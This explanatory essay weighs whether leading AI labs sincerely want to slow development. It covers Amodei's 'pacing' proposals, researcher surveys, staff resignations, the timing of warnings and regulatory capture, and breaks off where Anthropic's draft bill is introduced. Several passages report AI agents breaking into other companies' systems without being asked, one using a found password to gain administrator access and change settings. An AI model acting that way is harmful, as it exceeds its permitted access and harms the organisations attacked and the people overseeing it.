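# Are AI developers' safety concerns credible? The dispute over whether leading labs mean it when they call for a slowdown

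## What the dispute is about

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the United States Congress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to limit how fast companies like his may develop artificial intelligence. He said Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The same day, the leaders of its rival OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

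Critics immediately attacked Anthropic's plan. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed only at the biggest developers would let those developers write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan blog. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes a reply by David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious". Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

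The dispute is over whether the people who run the leading AI companies mean what they say about the dangers of their products. The answer matters in practice to lawmakers because the companies see their most capable models long before anyone else does, and much of what outsiders know about those models comes from the companies.

### Labs, models and kinds of delay

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The usual examples are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind.

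These companies build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and most compute-heavy stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. The lab then trains it further to carry out tasks and tries to make it behave as people intend, a property called alignment. Next, the lab tests the model. By then, its own staff may already be using the model for their work. This internal deployment can begin long before the public hears of the model. The lab releases the model last, sometimes to a few vetted organisations before everyone else.

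News reports call a hold-up at any of these points a "delay" or a "pause", but it matters which point is meant. A lab that delays pretraining has no stronger model to sell or use in the meantime, though it can keep improving the models it has already pretrained. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay of this kind at Anthropic, lasting at least six weeks. A pause later in training interrupts work on a partly trained model. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July.

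A lab that holds back a release keeps the model away from people who might misuse it and gives up sales, but it can still use the model to help develop the next one. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its systems. A lab could in principle withhold every model for a year, use the computing power that would have served customers for research, and end the year further ahead. Anthropic is trying to address this with a new 14-day rule. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable.

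Government restrictions caused some delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such episodes are not evidence of how willing a company is to restrain itself.

### The events in order

- 2019: OpenAI called its text-writing model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Amodei then led the research team that built it, as the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.
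- March 2023: an open letter asked all AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.
- April 2026: Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software.
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to.
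- 12 September 2026: Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its direction within the day.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading, after the largest initial public offering on record.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published his second essay and OpenAI its statement on superintelligence.

Staff at the labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", between the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's first essay. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The letter was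 cautious in that it left open when to use them, and Amodei's September essay went further.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei saw little merit in the 2023 pause proposal, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he stands by that view. He objected that nobody could say what the extra time would be for. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so safety researchers had little to study in them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the behaviour that worries him, so researchers can learn from them how to prevent it. He argues that if slowing down gave labs "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and the labs spent it on alignment, the risk would fall a great deal.

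This argument is about whether delay is useful, so Amodei can make it and still say that he was worried all along. But it covers only part of his case. He also writes that society needs more time to deliberate about how to use the technology, and that was as true in 2023 as it is now.

Two developments moved him. The first is that AI, he writes, has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the fear is that it will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. When he published, the evidence that the loop had begun came largely from the labs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided some outside support in November. After an eleven-week review inside Anthropic, it reported that the company's models were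 improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little to check METR's judgement against.

The Hugging Face incident was the other. It did little damage, and Amodei concedes that it is easy to dismiss. But he argues that the agents did little harm because their ability was limited, not because they were well disposed. A more skilled swarm with the same disposition could do catastrophic damage, he says, and within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over much of the internet. He presents that forecast as his own worry, and it rests on no published measurement. His claim that the failure was not OpenAI's alone has better support. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces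 delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed a comparable break-in by their own models before he wrote the essay, and Google disclosed three on 18 September, six days after it.

He proposes "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The plan has three steps.

1. Each lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
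2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. The United States and its allies seek agreements with China.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators on its own, but the rest depends on others. Amodei would like a year or two of extra time. He also holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he later put at rarely more than six to twelve months. According to the Indian Express, he argues that tighter controls on advanced chips would widen the American lead over the next three to five years and make room for negotiation. But he fears a catastrophic swarm within one year, so the main source of extra time would arrive well after the danger it is meant to address. On his own figures, coordination among American labs could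 provide some of the time he wants, but probably not all of it.

The word "pacing" is also ambiguous. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that takes the danger of advanced AI very seriously, defines it as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level within a given jurisdiction. Given a capability level and a date, an outsider could hold a government or an industry to that. Amodei asks companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, which requires someone to decide what is adequate. He has never asked for a halt, and in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

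### The first reception

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but the direction was correct. Altman had already raised the possibility after the Hugging Face incident, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

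These statements endorsed a direction. Berkowitz doubted that the four men meant the same thing by "slow". He also offered a less flattering explanation for their sudden agreement: with midterm elections 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders pressing for a forced pause, publicly embracing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. That night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their call would be exposed as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins". Suspicion also came from the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was a fool to reject regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

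### Four questions in one

People on all sides tend to argue about four questions at once: whether the labs' leaders believe what they say, whether they act on it, whether their actions reduce the risk, and whether those actions also serve the company.

In a May 2025 podcast, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), Sacks called loss of control over AI and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about". But he said Anthropic was hyping these concerns beyond any evidence, and he suspected an agenda. A critic can therefore think the danger is real and the warnings are self-serving. A speaker can also believe in a danger and still exaggerate it, so whether the speaker believes the warning may not have a yes-or-no answer.

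In his September dare, by contrast, he treats conduct as a test of belief, arguing that if the labs do not slow down, they never meant it. But a lab's leader may be frightened and still carry on because he expects less careful rivals to take his place if he stops. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Nor does a lab's sincerity determine whether its conduct makes the public safer. A lab might slow down in good faith and reduce no risk if the delay benefits a competitor with worse habits. A lab that cared only for its reputation might still make the public safer by hiring good security engineers to protect that reputation.

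Critics rely most on the link between self-interest and insincerity, but that link is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's founding strategy, which Amodei calls the race to the top, is based on the idea that a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them. He says that when a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. The strategy depends on reputation, so if it works as Amodei intends, Anthropic will look good and profit from it.

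An observer might start with some odds that Amodei is sincere and then learn that his warnings have improved Anthropic's standing. To revise the odds, the observer multiplies them by the probability of that benefit if Amodei is sincere, divided by its probability if he is not. A sincere race to the top and a competent marketing campaign should both produce the benefit, so this ratio is close to one and the odds hardly change. By the same rule, the warnings alone are poor evidence that anyone at Anthropic believes them, because a company that gains from sounding worried has reason to do so either way. Evidence has to come from things that an insincere company would be less likely to do.

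People take three positions on these questions. Some think the leaders sincerely believe in the danger, have made some sacrifices to act on it, and benefit from doing so but are not motivated mainly by that. Others think the talk of safety serves commercial interests, either by advertising products as frighteningly powerful or by encouraging rules that new competitors cannot afford. A third group accepts that the labs are sincere but thinks competition will keep them from slowing down enough to matter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Sanders, called the November plan inadequate on the night it appeared. His objection does not depend on whether Amodei's essay was sincere.

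## The case that the concerns are sincere

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in his October 2026 post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings about AI are not a way of selling it. He says the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the companies worry just as much as those inside. He adds that dozens of people have left the labs to raise the alarm, some of them giving up a great deal to do so. He also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", though that depends on how the warnings affect the companies' business.

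Evidence that a chief executive was worried about AI ten years earlier can make it more likely that a company's concerns are sincere. Its public warnings cannot do the same, because a company that wants to look worried can easily publish an essay.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

The oldest document that Alexander cites is a 62-page record of a debate on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei discussed strategy with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others who feared that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. He writes that he entered AI in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, soon saw that the technology would also bring serious risks, and was working on those risks by 2016. He is referring to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote with Paul Christiano and others. The paper uses a cleaning robot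 that might knock over a vase as its running example, and argues that researchers can discuss accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligence.

By July 2017 Amodei and Christiano made up OpenAI's entire technical safety team. Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that they were also thinking about how to get rival AI organisations to cooperate, including those that would join once they saw how powerful the technology was. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs, eventually working with an international body similar to NATO, might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

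This episode is more useful than the general statements of alarm because it is about the remedy. The second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan are agreement among labs and then agreement with China. His adviser was proposing something similar nine years earlier, before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to believe that Amodei invented the idea to protect Anthropic's market share.

Altman's early statement is the plainest. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked all governments to regulate it. But he also hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who was about to found a lab and counted himself among the good guys could write that sincerely and still stand to gain from it. In June of that year he remarked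 that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies", which some people take as a joke.

In 2014, Musk spoke of "summoning the demon", called AI "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He later agreed to give $10 million to AI safety work. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, so Alexander is not quite right that he had no business ventures in AI at the time, but the investment gave him no obvious reason to frighten people.

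The leaders describe the same danger as before but ask for something different, so Alexander overstates the match when he says that they gave "the exact same warnings" then as now. Amodei saw little merit in the 2023 pause proposal, so his call for slower development is recent, and statements from 2013 or 2017 cannot explain it.

The early record also includes some false alarms. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as anxious "to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the team's work was too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches cites the same habit, in the case of GPT-2, to suggest that the alarm is a sales routine. Either sincere fear or salesmanship could explain the GPT-2 warning. But Alexander also reports that Amodei spent years fighting Brockman's more commercial faction over safety and usually lost, which makes sincere fear more likely. If the alarm had been a sales technique,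 the people in charge of raising money should have welcomed it.

### Whether people with no stake agree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he is not worried.

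Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio had ties to a major AI company. That fits Bengio better than Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023 and, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), resigned to speak freely. The views of three eminent people cannot show what a profession thinks, so Alexander relies mainly on a survey.

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and presents the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project invited people at 19,874 email addresses in December 2024, all of whom had supposedly published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It did not publish the results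 until September 2026.

The relevant question asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, answered by 1,489 people in total, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%, which includes deliberate misuse by people and states. The two questions differ, but his estimate is ordinary for his profession.

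Outsiders seem to be about as worried as the labs' leaders about how badly things could go, but the two groups agree much less about how soon that could happen or what to do. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm of agents within a year. Portfolio also reports that, when asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Far more, 72%, supported more safety research.

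*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, the mechanism that troubles Amodei most, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics among them were more sceptical than the frontier-lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

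Both sets of answers predate the events of 2026, and Alexander guesses that the figures would be higher today. He may be right, but there is little evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers in early October 2026, in which almost 40% thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down. The poll is small, and its question differs from the one AI Impacts asked.

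### How far to trust the survey

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the mix of people who answered, but it cannot show whether worried and unworried people within each group answered equally often, because nobody knows the views of those who didn't respond.

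Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at an event at Harvard a version of the extinction question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The wording and date also differed, so self-selection does not explain the whole gap.

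In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 760 people put the risk at 10% or more, which is less than 4% of those invited. The true share is surely higher, because this figure counts everyone who didn't reply as unworried. But the claim that "over half of AI researchers" hold this view applies only to those who replied.

A further reason for caution is that the survey's even-odds date moved from 2042 to 2098 when the question was about when people could automate every occupation. The definitions differ somewhat, but 56 years is a large gap between two descriptions of nearly the same thing. People whose forecasts move that far with the wording probably do not have a firm estimate of the probability of human extinction either.

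Extinction is not most researchers' first concern either. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer freely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three areas of risk concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. These results are consistent with the 10% median, because a person can take a remote catastrophe seriously and still worry more about other things.

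The best-informed people might be the most worth listening to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

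Even a perfect survey would mainly be evidence about whether the danger is real, and only indirect evidence about motive. If a large share of researchers with no company to promote fear extinction, money isn't needed to explain why an executive professes the same fear, though critics sometimes treat the fear as too outlandish to have any other explanation. An observer should start out thinking it quite likely that any given lab leader holds the belief. No poll of academics can settle whether he talks about it more loudly when it suits his company.

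### The people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By Alexander's account, refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take equity back from former staff, but Kokotajlo did not know that when he refused. He now leads the AI Futures Project and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

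Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces part of the thread in which Coxon announced his resignation. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear.

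If Coxon is right, the labs' public statements understate their leaders' concerns rather than exaggerate them. His claim is second-hand and names nobody. He also wants the public to take the danger seriously, so reporting that insiders are frightened helps his case. But he was accusing these people of gambling with human lives, and he had no reason to protect their reputations.

Coxon's critics looked mainly at how the news spread. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter by Amuse on X that takes up an argument by David Sacks, points out that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and that professional advocates of AI regulation shared the thread within minutes. Some of these advocates' organisations receive money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. *Claude's cultish creators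 see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon.

These are fair reasons to doubt that the reaction to his post was spontaneous, or that all the groups that amplified it were unconnected to Anthropic. But they are little help in judging whether Coxon meant what he wrote. Someone who gives up a fortune to be heard will naturally seek an audience, and the newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Coxon's answer to WIRED is more telling. Asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He was forecasting what competition would do to the labs and revealed no misconduct, so his resignation is good evidence of his own fears but weak evidence about how Anthropic behaves.

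Others left long before Coxon and have grown more worried since. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

All these people showed what they themselves believe. To infer that Altman or Amodei is sincere, Alexander must also assume that the leaders saw the same evidence and drew similar conclusions. It is plausible that they drew similar conclusions about the danger, but the people who left plainly disagree with them on how to respond, or they would have stayed.

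### The people who stayed

Employees who criticise their employer take a risk too, so their warnings may be worth more than the company's own. The best-known example is the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatures, about 1,200 in all, show that the concern reaches well beyond a few executives. But the letter is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it asked the US government to act and did not ask the labs themselves to slow down, and employees risk little by signing a letter their employer has endorsed.

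Some employees have gone further in their own names. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is stronger than the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, which set no deadline. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an OpenAI researcher, said the leading labs were in effect running a race blindfolded.

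In November, Axios reported on staff who doubt that their companies can release the strongest models they have built. Unlike the letter, these doubts concern products the companies want to sell, which makes them awkward for an employer. However, they come only from staff who chose to voice them, who may not represent their colleagues.

The same difficulty affects the nonprofit Palisade Research's interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likened humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, as Palisade admits. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious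 of her because a lab pays her salary. The interviews show that some well-placed people are frightened, but not how common that fear is among the thousands of others at these companies.

### Sincere beliefs that suit the job

Alexander is right that nobody invented these fears to sell Claude or ChatGPT. The early statements make that very unlikely, and the fact that some people gave up equity makes it even less likely. But someone can hold a belief for good reasons and still choose to voice it when doing so benefits them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange in which Amodei listed decisions that had lost his company money or goodwill, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and observed that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi does not think any of these decisions was a scheme, though he suspects that other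 considerations forced several of them. Amodei's beliefs in 2013 don't establish what motivated a particular decision in 2026.

People's beliefs can also change to fit their jobs. Many of those quoted here build AI for a living but have not persuaded themselves that it is safe, which counts in favour of their sincerity about the danger. Their belief that the world is better off with them building it deserves more suspicion. Amodei recalls once facing the "haunting" question of whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and this led him to the race to the top. According to Yeni Akit, Kokotajlo says senior people at the labs generally see themselves as the good side and think things would get worse if they stopped.

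Lab employees who think their presence helps may be right, but their agreement is poor evidence of it, because a lab will tend to contain people who think this whether or not it is true. People who reach the opposite conclusion leave, as Coxon did. One Google DeepMind researcher told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His record is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that, as the head of a newly listed company, he would reach that conclusion in time or act on it.

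## The case that safety talk serves the labs' commercial interests

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that Anthropic gets accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture when it advocates regulation.

Critics make at least four different charges, though they often combine them. Some think the warnings advertise the product, because a dangerous model must be a powerful one. Sacks thinks the labs want rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Others object that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from harm AI already does. And some suspect that when a lab has to slow down for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power, it presents the delay as caution. One charge could be true of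 a lab without the others being true, and evidence for one can count against another.

### Danger as advertising

If a company announces that its model is too good at breaking into computers to release, potential customers such as banks learn that the model is very good with computers, and investors learn that the company is ahead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, argues for regulation partly on the ground that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The same finding would work equally well as advertising for the model.

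According to press reports, Altman himself made this charge in April 2026, the month Anthropic withheld Mythos, when he complained of "fear-based marketing". By September he was endorsing Amodei's call for pacing, and on 30 November he opened a post, quoted by Tech Trenches, with "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people." He may have changed his mind because his own company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, or he may only have wanted to disparage a rival in April. Both positions are weak evidence, since he was first talking about a competitor's product and OpenAI later had its own reputation to repair.

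The labs have publicised both what their models can do and what they do without permission. A company that used danger as advertising would keep quiet about the second, since plenty of customers want a model that finds security flaws but nobody wants one that goes looking for passwords. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Securities law punishes companies that hide such things from investors, so the prospectus is weak evidence of Anthropic's candour. But no law obliged Amodei to write his September essay, which centred on disobedient models and said that Anthropic had had incidents of its own.

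Hype therefore explains the warnings about what AI can do better than it explains the warnings about losing control of it. Warnings about jobs fall in between. Telling employers that software can do their employees' work is close to a sales pitch, whatever the speaker intends. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June proposal, Amodei says he raises the subject so that governments and companies can prepare, and that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the staff they have. This may be true, but a customer who wants to cut staff can buy the same product.

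### Warnings, launches and share sales

Tech Trenches cites the timing of AI safety warnings as evidence that they are advertising. It lists warnings by Amodei and others since 2019 and argues that every one in 2026 came around the same time as a product launch or a financing event. The author admits there is no proof that the timing was deliberate, but thinks the pattern is clear enough without it.

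Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, so it makes sense to check the six months from then until the end of November. The date of the June essay comes from Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and the other dates come from Tech Trenches and Freedom Bunker.

| Warning | Nearest launch or financing step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June: *When AI builds itself*, co-written by Anthropic's Jack Clark | 1 June: confidential filing | 3 days |
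| 10 June: *Policy on the AI Exponential* | 9 June: release of Fable 5 | 1 day |
| 12 September: *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 22 September: release of Opus 5.5 | 10 days |
| 30 November: *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | 19 November: shares begin trading | 11 days |

The calendar should also include the public filing of the prospectus on 26 October and the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which makes six commercial events in 183 days. The last row qualifies as a coincidence only if a gap of 11 days is allowed, and 90 of the 183 days fall that close to one of the six events. A day picked at random would therefore qualify about half the time, and four days picked independently at random would all qualify about 6% of the time.

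The estimate of six per cent, which would be mildly suspicious, is too low because the six events leave out some of Anthropic's releases that summer. Each extra launch that doesn't overlap with the others adds 23 days on which a warning would count as a hit, and two of them would raise the chance of four hits to about 30%. The two June publications came six days apart and were hardly independent. Nobody would have chosen an 11-day limit before looking at the dates. A fair test would fix the limit first and include every warning, among them *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Tech Trenches leaves out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates it to 26 January, the week after Amodei appeared at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Some of the older entries are weaker still, such as Amodei's July 2023 testimony to the Senate,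 which schedules its own hearings.

Even if warnings do cluster around product launches, the timing would be weak evidence of motive, because both marketing and sincere fear could produce it. A lab's staff work with a new model before the public sees it, so if the model frightens them, they will tend to publish their warnings around the time of its launch.

The November essay is the hardest to explain as a way of raising money, because it was published eleven days after investors had bought the shares, at $83 each and $81.3 billion in all. Before the sale, Anthropic had described the training delay only as a risk to its business. Anyone who wanted the delay to raise the offering price would have published the essay first. The shares rose on the day the essay was published, but that benefited existing shareholders, presumably including Anthropic's staff.

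### Rules that suit large firms

The accusation of regulatory capture, that large labs support safety rules to hold back smaller rivals, depends on fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year in tests, paperwork and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 10% for a company with $500 million. The larger company might even welcome the law if it gained more from rivals giving up than it spent on compliance.

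Sacks applied this argument to start-ups in his October 2025 post, which also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Yann LeCun, the sceptic among deep learning's three Turing Award winners, applied it to open models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2025, when a US senator reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report that hackers had used Claude for espionage, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the aim was to regulate open models out of existence. Regulation is a particular problem for open models because, if a regulator objects, a company can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, as it could a model that runs only on its own servers.

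Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that. According to Tech Trenches, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called the September proposal unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI.

Some of these critics have money at stake too. LeCun runs an AI company. Huang sells chips, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Huang's interest in chip sales and Amodei's in Anthropic's share price don't prove either man wrong.

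The economist Bruce Yandle described this mix of motives in a 1983 article about what he called bootleggers and Baptists. Several American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it wrong to sell drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. A politician could take the bootleggers' support in private while repeating the Baptists' arguments in public. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or show that the laws were bad.

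The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" argument to AI in 2023, casting the chief executives who ask for regulation as bootleggers, who support it because they profit from it. But a lab's founder can be sincerely concerned and also stand to profit. Amodei worried about AI safety before he had anything to sell, and his company now has large commercial interests, so there is little use in asking which motive is the real one.

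Yandle's idea is more useful as a guide to where to look for commercial motive. Baptists and bootleggers both want a law but disagree about what it should contain. Baptists, for example, would also want the bootleggers arrested. A lab's preferred rules can likewise be compared with those that worried people with nothing to sell would choose. If the differences consistently favour the lab, it is probably pursuing its own interests.

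### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a draft federal bill to lawmakers. The company confirmed this the same day, and the full 37-page draft came out soon afterwards.

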